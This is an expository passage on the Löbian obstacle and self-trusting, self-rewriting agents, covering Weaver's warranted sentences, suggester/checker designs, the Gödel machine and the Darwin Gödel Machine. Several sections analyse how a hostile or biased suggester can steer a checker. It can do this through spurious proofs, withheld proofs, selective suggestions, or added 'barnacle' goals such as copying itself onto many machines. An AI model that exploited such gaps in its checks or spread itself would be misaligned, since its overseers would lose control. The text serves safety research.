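The spaceship illustrates the first of four puzzles that Weaver collected, mostly from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. In each, the agent seems to have good enough reason to act, but the strict rule stops it.

In another puzzle, an agent can't rely on a proof that it knows how to find but hasn't carried out. For example, let A be "this sentence has no T-proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". T has a short proof of □A. If A has a T-proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, then A is provable. If it doesn't, a finite calculation can confirm this, which proves A. But if T is consistent, A is true, so any T-proof of A is too long for a real agent to write out. An agent that may act only on a proof of A therefore never acts, while the relaxed rule lets it act at once on the short proof of □A.

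The relaxed rule doesn't help with the ticket machine. PA proves that every case of Goodstein's theorem is provable, but it proves neither the theorem nor that the theorem is provable, so the agent leaves the machine off. Weaver doesn't think that every gap between the cases and the general claim is a puzzle. For example, perhaps no run of a hundred 9s occurs in the first n digits of π, for any n. We could then verify each case by calculation, but there might be no single reason that covers them all. The ticket machine is more frustrating because the agent has already proved that it could prove every case.

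In the last puzzle, T proves "A or □A", but the agent doesn't know which is true. In the interview, the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true and provably safe if it is false. The hypothesis was still open in 2014, so the agent could prove neither A nor □A. Another example does not depend on an open problem. Suppose an alarm rings if a program ever finds a contradiction in T, and the agent may open a door only if A, "the alarm never rings", is true. If T is consistent, A is true, and if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A. So T proves "A or □A". But a sound T proves neither A nor □A, so the agent leaves the door shut.

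This problem doesn't affect goals with a written-out deadline. When A is a bounded claim, T can prove that if A is true, a calculation proves it. T therefore proves A → □A, so it can derive □A from "A or □A".

The agent can't avoid these puzzles by deleting every □ from what it has proved. PA proves Gödel's second theorem, which says that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

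### Tests that approve too much or too little

We could add "A or □A" to the list of sentences that permit an action, but then we would also want "A or □(A or □A)", and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to cover the whole list with one self-referential test. Let Q be the sentence "b is acceptable", defined so that:

> Q holds exactly when A is true or T proves Q.

T then proves □Q → Q immediately from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T proves Q whatever b is, so the agent may do anything.

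Any test with this property has the same flaw. Suppose the agent does b after proving Q(b) and wants to rely on a copy that uses the same test. If it can prove □Q(b) → Q(b) for every action b, then by Löb's theorem it can prove Q(b) for every b, including disastrous actions.

A more cautious test is "for some number k, A is provable with k layers of □". This is safe if T is sound, because soundness lets us remove the layers one at a time until only A is left. But the agent can't use this test to rely on a copy. It knows the copy has proved that such a k exists, but it can't infer from this that such a k exists. If the copy reported a specific k, such as 1,584, the agent could add one layer and act on 1,585.

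*Naturalistic trust among AIs* argues that insisting on the number is right. The post imagines a mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor stated it, having heard it from her own advisor, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone has carefully checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. This can't happen if each person attaches a number larger than the one they received, because somebody within 1,585 steps must then have proved it.

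The post's author expected Yudkowsky to object that only an infinitely large world contains such a chain. The author answered that standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so a method of reasoning that goes wrong in them can also produce a formal contradiction. One commenter replied that a chain with a first advisor would cause no trouble. But an agent has to trust its successors rather than its ancestors, and there may be no last successor.

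Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered splitting the rule in two. The agent needs a proof that an action achieves G before it acts on the outside world, but only a proof that its new version will follow the same two rules before it rewrites itself. Such an agent can approve an exact copy of its program, and an observer who trusts T can see that every outside action will still have a valid proof.

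As with a clause that permits exact copies, the drawback is that whether the agent trusts a program depends on where that program runs. It is also unclear which rule applies if the agent uses a robot arm to rewire its own processor. Payor revived the related idea of proving that later safety proofs will exist, but expected it to be brittle as well.

### What the waterfall can infer from its cases

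Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a theory that could always infer "all cases hold" from "every case is provable", and they claimed that the waterfall met this requirement. Weaver showed that no consistent theory can meet this requirement if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms, because it would then prove its own consistency.

T₀, the waterfall's first theory, is a theory of this kind, so it can't always make the step for its own proofs. It can still make a weaker step, from "T₁ proves every case" to "all cases hold". This is enough to switch on the ticket machine, because T₁ contains PA. T₀ still can't prove its own consistency this way, because it can't show that T₁ proves every case of "g does not code a contradiction in T₀". If one of these cases were false, T₀ would be inconsistent, but T₁ might still be consistent, in which case T₁ would not prove the false case.

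This weaker claim also has the waterfall's usual drawback. T₁ proves some false statements, so a general claim accepted in T₀ in this way may be false.

### Warranted sentences

Weaver's own solution adds a new notion to the theory. A sentence is assertible, or warranted, if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Such a justification need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write W(A) for "A is warranted". Its main axioms are:

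```
A → W(A)
W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B))
W(A and B) ↔ W(A) and W(B)
W(A or B) ↔ W(A) or W(B)
W(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, W(A(n))
```

The first axiom rests on the assumption that we can always recognise a justification as one, so anything that justifies A also shows that A is warranted. Weaver leaves out the converse, W(A) → A. Adopting it would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that use the converse itself, which is circular.

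The logic is intuitionistic. In ordinary logic, "A or not A" is an axiom, but here it isn't available for sentences that contain W. To see why, take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not warranted":

1. Suppose L. Then L is not warranted, but by the first axiom it is.
2. This is a contradiction, so L is false.
3. By the first axiom, "not L" is warranted.

The argument stops here without reaching a contradiction, because deriving L would require showing that L isn't warranted. We can show only that if L were warranted, 0 = 1 would be warranted too. Adding W(A) → A would make the theory inconsistent, because the falsity of L would then imply that L isn't warranted, which is what L states. Adding "L is warranted or it isn't" would let the theory prove that 0 = 1 is warranted.

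Let T_W be T with these axioms and one more, which states that all the other axioms are warranted. T_W can then prove, as a single theorem, that for every sentence A, if T_W proves A, then W(A). The extra axiom is warranted by A → W(A), and any line that follows from warranted lines by modus ponens is also warranted, so every line of every proof is warranted.

Weaver then lets W(A) permit any action that A permits. With □ now meaning provability in T_W, the four puzzles come out as follows:

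```
outside prover, or a
proof not carried out:    □A  →  W(A)

every case provable:      for every n, □A(n)
                          →  for every n, W(A(n))
                          →  W(for every n, A(n))

disjunction:              A or □A  →  W(A) or W(A)  →  W(A)
```

The agent can now build the ship, switch on the ticket machine and open the door. It can also prove that the consistency of T_W is warranted, although it can't prove that T_W is consistent. But a report that doesn't state its number of layers is still a problem. From □□A the agent gets W(W(A)), which permits the action because W(A) does. If the agent doesn't know the number of layers, it can't derive a statement with any particular number of Ws.

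### Who vouches for the warrant?

The agent can't infer from W(A) that its goal will be met. The designers decide that W(A) is good enough, so somebody outside the system has to justify that decision. Weaver justified it by proving that if T is sound, T_W never proves any of W(A), W(W(A)) and so on when A is a false sentence of arithmetic. An observer who accepts that T is sound can therefore rely on the agent's actions.

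Weaver showed, starting from F, that consistency isn't enough. The enlarged theory is still consistent, because we can extend any model of F by counting every sentence as warranted. But the theory proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1, so it proves that 0 = 1 is warranted. It also proves, as a result, that every other sentence is warranted, so the agent may take any action. As with the simpler relaxed rule, even a deadline of 1,000 steps doesn't prevent this.

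The new rule lets an agent use another's proofs, but building a successor that acts for itself is harder. One option is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, which makes it an outside prover like the program in the spaceship example. Another is to give the successor a stricter test. If W(G) means "G is warranted" and W⁹(G) applies W nine times, then a parent that accepts W⁹(G) can build a child that accepts only W⁸(G) or better. This works because W⁸(G) is warranted once the child has proved it, and that is what W⁹(G) means. The grandchild has to prove W⁷(G), and after a few more generations there are no Ws left to remove.

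For an endless line of agents, Weaver used a sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly 1 larger than the next. Ordinary numbers can't descend forever, so the theory has no standard model, but the added axioms create no contradiction, for the same reason as in PAK⁺. Unlike the waterfall's agents, these agents all reason in the same theory, and only their tests differ. Weaver assumed that versions of his theorems would hold for this larger theory but didn't prove it.

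He also thought any solution to the problem as posed would probably have to be nonstandard. In the interview with MIRI, he reported that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since proved a theorem that made this precise. He preferred Fallenstein's κ method to his own, but felt that "something essential is missing" from the description of the problem.

### Dropping a condition of Löb's theorem

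Another approach is to change the logic so that the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* does this by dropping inner necessitation from logics that describe an agent's knowledge and belief instead of its proofs. In the standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows A knows that it knows A. The second principle is inner necessitation with "knows" in place of "proves". Löb's theorem then applies, and an agent that can consider self-referential sentences ends up knowing everything, including contradictions.

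The new logics keep the principle that knowledge is true, but an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. The same goes for belief. In the stronger of the two logics, an agent that believes A must not also believe that it doesn't know A. In the weaker one, it must not know that it doesn't know A.

This isn't much use to an agent that searches for proofs. Provability in PA satisfies inner necessitation, because anyone who has a proof can check that it is one, so "knows" in these logics can't mean "has proved in PA".

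Knowledge also remains contradictory if self-referential sentences are allowed, as the paper insists they should be. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, derives a contradiction for provability without using inner necessitation, and his argument works just as well for knowledge. Let γ be equivalent to "the agent doesn't know γ":

1. If the agent knows γ, then γ is true, because knowledge is true.
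2. If the agent knows γ, then γ is false, by the definition of γ.
3. So the agent doesn't know γ.
4. This is what γ states, so γ is true.
5. The logic has proved γ, so by necessitation the agent knows γ, which contradicts line 3.

The paper uses small models of possible worlds to show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from its axioms, but it doesn't show that these models can accommodate a sentence like γ. Halbach's argument doesn't apply to belief, because these logics don't assume that beliefs are true. Without that assumption, though, a parent can't make the inference it needs, from its child's belief that an action is good to the conclusion that it is.

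The logician Dan Willard constructed weakened theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory as strong as PA. They can do this because they don't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Joining two proofs end to end gives a text whose code is roughly as large as the product of their codes, and a proof that a proof exists has a still larger code. A theory that can't prove such large numbers exist can't carry out distribution and inner necessitation in the usual way.

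The theories can still express multiplication, but only as a relation that holds between some numbers. If a theory also doesn't prove that every two numbers have a sum, it can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs that use modus ponens. Otherwise, it can do so only for a more restricted style of proof. An agent that reasoned in such a theory would lose much of ordinary arithmetic. It still couldn't, in general, approve a copy of itself, because Willard's theories prove that they contain no contradiction, but not that whatever they prove is true.

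## What if the proof searcher, the sensors or the probabilities are unreliable?

In the designs so far, one program searches for proofs, checks them and acts on them. Searching is the hardest part, and a powerful search program may be too complicated for anyone to verify. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it makes sense to have a separate, simple program do the checking and to rely only on that program.

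### A suggester and a checker

Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and checker divide the work in this way. The suggester sends an action b and a text p, and the checker runs this program:

```
checker(b, p):
    if p is a proof in T of "the agent does b → G": do b
    otherwise: do nothing
```

The checker acts only on valid proofs, so if T is sound, the result is still either G or the null outcome, even if the suggester is faulty or hostile. In the two-register example, a hostile suggester could leave both numbers at 0 by sending gibberish, or choose which register gets the 2 and which gets the 6, but it could not make the checker write 3 and 5.

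The split also helps a parent build a cleverer child. The parent has to verify only the child's checker, so the child's suggester can use methods that the parent can't follow. The parent still has to overcome the Löbian obstacle, because it has to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

A hostile suggester still has some influence. It can choose when the agent does nothing, which matters if inaction is occasionally harmful. If several actions achieve G, it can propose the most wasteful one. The guarantee also assumes that the suggester affects the world only through the checker, which is false if, for example, it has an internet connection and can send messages without proving anything.

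### A valid proof of the worse choice

The guarantee "null outcome or G" doesn't carry over to an agent that looks for the best action. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate searcher:

```
universe:
    pay 5 if the agent takes action 1, otherwise pay 10

agent:
    get a text p from the searcher
    if, for some a and u, p is a proof of
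        "(agent takes a → payoff is u) and
         (agent does not take a → payoff is at most u)":
        take a
    otherwise: work out what to do without the searcher
```

Let X be the sentence the agent looks for, with a = 1 and u = 5. A hostile searcher goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then passes it to the agent. If X is provable, the agent receives a valid proof of X and takes action 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its "if" part is false. This shows that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

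This is the usual kind of spurious proof, but the agent's own search didn't produce it. On its own, the agent might have worked out that it could get 10.

The checker had a proof of "agent takes action 1 → payoff is 5", and that guarantee held when the agent took action 1 and got 5. But the agent's goal was to get the best payoff, and whether 5 was the best depends on what the other actions would have brought. A spurious proof gives no information about that. A goal such as "the registers hold the right numbers" avoids the problem because it describes only what actually happens.

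The agent could therefore set a fixed target, such as a payoff of 10. A hostile searcher could not make it take action 1, because a sound theory would not prove that action 1 yields 10. But the searcher could withhold the proof that the other action does. If the agent then lowered its target to 5, the searcher could give it a proof that action 1 meets the new target. Benson-Tilsen's rule of trying the highest payoff first therefore works only if the searcher doesn't withhold proofs. The chicken rule has the same limitation, since a hostile searcher won't supply the proof that would trigger it.

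A searcher can also do this by accident. Suppose the universe does a long calculation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that action 2 is best has to include that calculation, which makes it much longer, but the spurious proof for action 1 can leave it out. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation returns 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action for a bad reason, so such a success doesn't show that the searcher is reliable.

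### Successors with extra goals

A parent can approve a child that also does other things, even if the parent's goal describes only what happens. Suppose the parent's goal G is to get the right numbers into the registers by step 1,000. A suggester might propose a child that writes 2 and 6 and then copies the suggester onto every machine it can reach. The checker approves this child because it achieves G.

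The child's rule for acting may also include the extra goal. Let H be "the suggester's program is on at least ten machines". A child that acts only when it can prove "G and H" meets a stricter standard than its parent, so a parent that can trust the child's proofs has no reason to reject it. The child will then build only successors that achieve both G and H, and one of these may add a third goal. Such goals are called barnacles because they attach to the original goal and later generations don't remove them.

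Barnacles can also stop the agents from acting. If H is impossible, the child never finds a proof that an action achieves both G and H, so it does nothing. A parent that accepts "null outcome or G" will approve that child too.

The designers could require every successor to have exactly the goal G. This keeps H out of the successor's rule for acting, but the successor could still choose an action that achieves G and has unwanted side effects. They could instead write restrictions into G, such as a requirement that no other register changes. That is easy in a world with two registers, but in a larger world they would have to think of every side effect that matters. An agent that maximised a payoff would reject extra goals that reduced that payoff, but it would be comparing actions again, and Slepnev's searcher exploits that comparison.

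### What the child sees

A parent usually builds a child to handle situations the parent can't foresee, so the child needs sensors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their agents to deterministic worlds that the agents only partly know, and this adds a new gap to the parent's proof.

Suppose the goal is for a tank to hold between 50 and 100 litres at step 1,000. At step 900, the child will read a gauge and either add 40 litres or add nothing. The parent doesn't know what the gauge will show. If it shows 30, the child proves that adding 40 litres achieves the goal. But this proof uses the reading as an extra premise, so it is not a proof in T alone. The parent's argument now needs these steps:

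```
1. The gauge shows 30 and the child adds 40 litres
       → □(the tank holds 30 litres →
           (the child adds 40 litres → G))
2. The sentence inside □ is true           trust in T's proofs
3. The gauge shows 30
       → the tank holds 30 litres          trust in the gauge
4. The gauge shows 30 and the child
       adds 40 litres → G                  from 1, 2 and 3
```

Even if the parent can trust T's proofs, it still needs line 3 for every possible reading. For a single gauge, it needs only one axiom, "for every n, if the gauge shows n, the tank holds n litres". But a child with cameras, instruments and reports from other agents could learn many kinds of facts, so the parent would need a general claim that everything the child believes is true.

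With that claim, the parent can complete its proof. The child's axioms and observations are true, and the rules of logic never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so all the child's conclusions are true. This covers lines 2 and 3.

The claim is hard to state because, as the logician Alfred Tarski showed, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for all the sentences of its own language. If it could, it could state the liar paradox. The parent therefore needs a word for "true" that is missing from the child's language, and axioms for that word. With these the parent can prove that the child's theory is consistent, so the parent's theory is stronger than the child's. The child can't make the same claim about a successor that reasons as it does, so each generation again has to be weaker than the one before it, as in the tower PA(7), PA(6) and so on.

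The claim may also be false. Suppose the gauge sticks at 30 when the tank holds 90 litres. The child correctly proves that adding 40 litres achieves the goal if the tank holds 30, so it adds them and overfills the tank. The child's theory may remain consistent, as with a false axiom about the registers.

Adding a second gauge can make the child's theory inconsistent. If one gauge shows 30, the other shows 90, and the child accepts both readings as premises, it can prove that any action achieves the goal. A person would conclude that at least one gauge was broken, but the child can't withdraw a premise it has accepted. It needs probabilities to weigh one reading against the other.

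### The coin and the $20 threshold

Probabilities create a problem for the split between suggester and checker. Suppose a fair coin has been flipped, but the agent can't see the result. Action b pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and doing nothing pays nothing. The expected payoff of b is ½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30. The agent does b whenever it receives a proof that b's expected payoff is at least $20.

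The suggester can see the coin. It sends nothing when the coin shows heads and sends the calculation above when it shows tails. The calculation is correct given what the agent knew beforehand, so the checker accepts it. The agent gets $10 every time it acts, but it averages only $5 per round because it does nothing on heads.

The agent's mistake is to ignore that the suggestion arrived. Given the suggestion, the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 1, and the expected payoff is $10.

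A logical proof has no such weakness. If T proves that b pays at least $20 however the coin lands, that stays true after the agent learns why the suggester sent the proof. Logic is monotonic, but probability isn't, because one more fact can raise a probability from 1/2 to 1 or lower it to 0. So besides verifying the calculation, the checker has to know that the suggester left out nothing relevant.

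The agent could take account of the suggester's behaviour, but this requires a reliable model of the suggester, which the split was supposed to make unnecessary. It could instead demand at least $20 in the worst case, but then it would reject b even from an honest suggester. Where possible, the best solution is to make the suggester commit to its proposal before anyone flips the coin, so that the agent averages $30.

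To its parent, a child that acts on expected payoffs is like a suggester. If the child sees the coin and uses the same $20 threshold, it does b only on heads and gets $50, so the parent is right to trust it. If the parent has seen tails and the child hasn't, the parent shouldn't accept the child's estimate of $30. In general, if a child starts with its parent's probabilities and then learns more, the parent expects the child's estimates to match the parent's own on average. This could replace a parent's trust in its child's proofs, but only if the parent can assign probabilities to the results of reasoning like its own.

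### Probabilities about probabilities

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probabilities of this kind can exist. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their function P assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

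To see how this avoids the liar paradox, take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L has a probability below 1/2":

1. Suppose P(L) is below 1/2. Then P is certain of this, which is what L states, so P(L) is 1.
2. Suppose P(L) is above 1/2. Then P is certain of this, so it is certain that L is false, and P(L) is 0.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) is exactly 1/2.

This last case involves no contradiction, because P describes its own probabilities only to within a margin. The margin can be as small as we like, but P can't assign probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is exactly 1/2.

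According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, along with a plan to prove it using a fixed-point theorem. Such a theorem shows that a suitable P exists without giving a way to compute it. The system also has a version of the procrastination paradox, so it doesn't yet give an agent a safe way to trust its successors.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later presented a computable method for assigning probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements about long computations and about the method's own probabilities, and for improving them over time. Traditionally, an agent's probabilities count as rational only if no bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it would accept and that would together guarantee it a loss. A bookmaker who has done more calculations than the agent can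 often find such bets, so logical induction requires only that they be hard to find.

### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues looked for tiling results about agents that maximise expected utility and don't need proofs before they act. They count an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version. They used updateless decision theory because many other agents have a reason to modify themselves.

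For example, suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But once an ordinary agent learns that the coin landed heads, paying would only lose it $10, so it refuses. It would gain by rewriting itself before the flip so that it pays. An updateless agent judges its actions by its prior, the probabilities it started with, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

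The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewrites. The two have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

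A more realistic agent chooses its response to each observation separately, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red, even though it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

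A second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the actions of any good enough policy also look good one at a time. Demski and colleagues called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five more detailed assumptions:

- Each rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not another rewrite.
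- Fixing a response by a rewrite has the same value as outwardly identical behaviour without the rewrite, if the agent would give that response anyway.
- When the agent considers a pair of actions, it expects the later one, chosen by maximising, to be worth at least as much as the best available option, even if it doesn't know which option that is.
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of actions.
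- The agent is certain that it will choose by maximising expected utility.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For example, suppose an agent can rewrite itself in the morning to commit to an evening action, and the best evening action is worth 8. If the agent expects its evening choice to be worth 8 anyway, the rewrite gains it nothing. But if it thinks it may miscalculate in the evening, and so expects only 7.5, it would rather commit to the best action in the morning.

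The third assumption is therefore very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean Principle. They also consider the limit on rewrites severe and describe their proofs as sketches. The theorem leaves open what the agent does when a rewrite is exactly as good as the alternative, and it applies to agents with harmful goals as well as good ones.

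*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third assumption. If the agent expects its later choice to be at most ε worse than the best one, rewriting itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. Under some further assumptions, the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds.

This average may not be enough to make the agent safe. Suppose the agent misjudges a rewrite in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes only a thousand mistakes in a million rounds, and the average keeps falling, but the mistakes never stop. One mistake can be disastrous if the rewrite is permanent. The note also offers a version that needs fewer assumptions but requires the agent to explore its options, which is dangerous for the same reason. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it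 never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

### When the starting probabilities are bad

An updateless agent relies on its prior, but Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. They would like the agent to use what it works out later, unless it has a good reason not to.

A variation of the prediction game illustrates this. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If all ten practice flips are heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is 11/12. Paying is worthwhile only if this probability is below 10/11, so the agent should refuse, provided that the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those ten flips. But if the predictor averages over every set of practice flips that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ten heads and pay, because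 the odds were even before the practice flips.

Evidence is harder to define when the agent learns by thinking. Its state at any moment is a long list of sentences with their probabilities, and a sentence that describes the whole list is too long to be on it. Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that deals with this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with some further conditions it would lead to a better tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

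Payor instead used only logic. His agent accepts copies of itself and an older design that requires a direct proof of safety, but it rejects a program that acts on a proof that a safety proof exists.

A reader suggested accepting a small risk at each generation if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first successor has a 0.5% chance of failing, the next 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, the total risk stays below 1% however many successors there are. Payor replied that we would first need a reason to trust the probabilities on questions of safety. He thought logical induction was the best approach available, since a logical inductor gradually learns to trust its own future probabilities. But as he understood it, the theory guarantees only that bad or adversarial influences have a finite total effect on those probabilities over infinite time. That doesn't tell us how long the agent must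 run before we can rely on its estimate that a successor is safe.

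## Has such an agent been built?

The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself when it proves that the change would be beneficial, is the most fully specified agent of this kind. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents appeared. The later Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself without such proofs. Other researchers still require proofs but have narrowed what a system has to prove.

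### The Gödel machine

*Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the environment using an ordinary method, such as a standard learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a different program would do better. The machine can rewrite any of its own code, including the proof searcher.

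Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting contents of memory (including the program itself), the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include ordinary mathematics, probability theory, and a definition of utility, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs with five instructions:

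- add an axiom to the proof
- apply a rule of logic to two earlier lines
- store a candidate replacement program
- read part of the memory and add its present contents to the proof as a theorem
- check whether the last line permits a switch to the candidate

None of these can add an invalid line, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof checker. The line that permits a switch is:

> Switching to the candidate at time t has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present program.

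Continuing includes searching for other candidates. Suppose the present program would earn 10 if it never changed, and a candidate that does no further searching would earn 20. If the searcher is about to find another candidate worth 100, waiting is worth nearly 100, so the machine can't prove in a sound theory that switching now is better. It therefore doesn't simply switch to the first improvement it finds. By Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, if the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative.

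"Global" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the comparison covers only what the present searcher would find. If the searcher would not reach the better candidate within the machine's lifetime, the candidate worth 20 passes the test.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption. The theorem covers every utility function the axioms can express, including ones with no deadline. Suppose the axioms include the false statement "Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent", and the machine has a single chance to switch to a program that earns 1 when a search for a contradiction in PA stops. If it doesn't switch, it earns 0.9 at the next step and nothing afterwards. The axioms are consistent and prove that the search stops, so they prove that switching is better. The machine therefore switches, but it earns nothing because the search never stops. The theorem needs either sound axioms or a lifetime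 with an explicitly specified end and utilities that a finite calculation can determine.

Schmidhuber thought some rewrites would be easy to justify. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher should save more time than the change takes. But the machine can't prove that even this rewrite is strictly better than making no change, because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent.

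The search is also far too slow. It divides its time among proof techniques in proportion to their probability, and longer techniques are less probable. With ten equally likely instructions, a technique of three instructions has a probability of 1/1,000, and one of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the right technique needs a million steps to run, the search takes a few billion steps to find the proof with the shorter technique and at least 10²⁶ with the longer one. At a billion steps per second, 10²⁶ steps take about three billion years. Schmidhuber proved that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but this measure ignores constant factors such as the 10²⁰ in this example.

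He accepted that the machine must pass over any improvement it can't prove, and argued that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they are beneficial. They argue that for most changes to an AI system, such a proof is impossible in practice. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool looks like an improvement, but the tool may confuse the language model that uses it.

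Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code that tells the model how to work. It then repeats this cycle:

1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
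3. The outer program tests the child on coding tasks.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents had better editing tools and chose among several attempts at a task. The gains carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. These models are now old, so the scores show the effect of the method, not what coding agents can do today.

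Keeping weak agents in the archive helped. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored worse than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. When they left the rewriting agent unchanged throughout, the gains soon tapered off.

The results also show that test scores can overstate an agent's ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. More tests reduce the problem, but they can't provide the confidence that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein wanted. Even if an agent passed all 200 of 200 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. With that risk at each of 100 rewrites, the chance of no failure would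 be about 22%.

Zhang and colleagues can tolerate failures because each agent runs in a sandbox with a time limit, and the archive still holds its parent. They warn that if the benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the cycle could make the system worse in that respect with each generation.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the outer program, not the agent, approves each successor, and the agents can't change that program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants but still doesn't prove anything about its rewrites.

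### Reflection in a theorem prover

The obstacle to a parent trusting its child is the step from "C is provable" to C. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements this step in HOL, a theorem prover for higher-order logic, where "for all" can range over sets and functions as well as numbers.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because two different theories are involved. "Provable" means provable in plain HOL, but the argument from provability to truth uses an extra axiom that a certain enormous infinite set exists. With that set, one can construct a model of plain HOL within HOL and show that everything provable in plain HOL is true in the model. This is one step down the tower of theories, as when AI(7) accepts AI(6). By assuming an endless series of such sets, Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, the κ method.

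The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked anonymous experts to review the paper. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, quotes one reviewer who found two things missing. The paper uses self-updating programs as its motivation but doesn't apply the method to one. It also defines what counts as a proof without providing a checker that can run inside HOL. A self-updating program would need such a checker because it would receive a proof as text and have to check that it is valid before using the reflection step.

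Soares agreed with the review. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but progress was slow because HOL needed work. Soares added that MIRI did not plan to build AI systems out of theorem provers, and that it wanted to encourage people who verify software to make tools for programs that change.

### Changes that carry their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that change while they run. The design has three parts: the system that changes, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that admits a change only with suitable evidence. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program. Like the suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's design, it doesn't have to be trusted.

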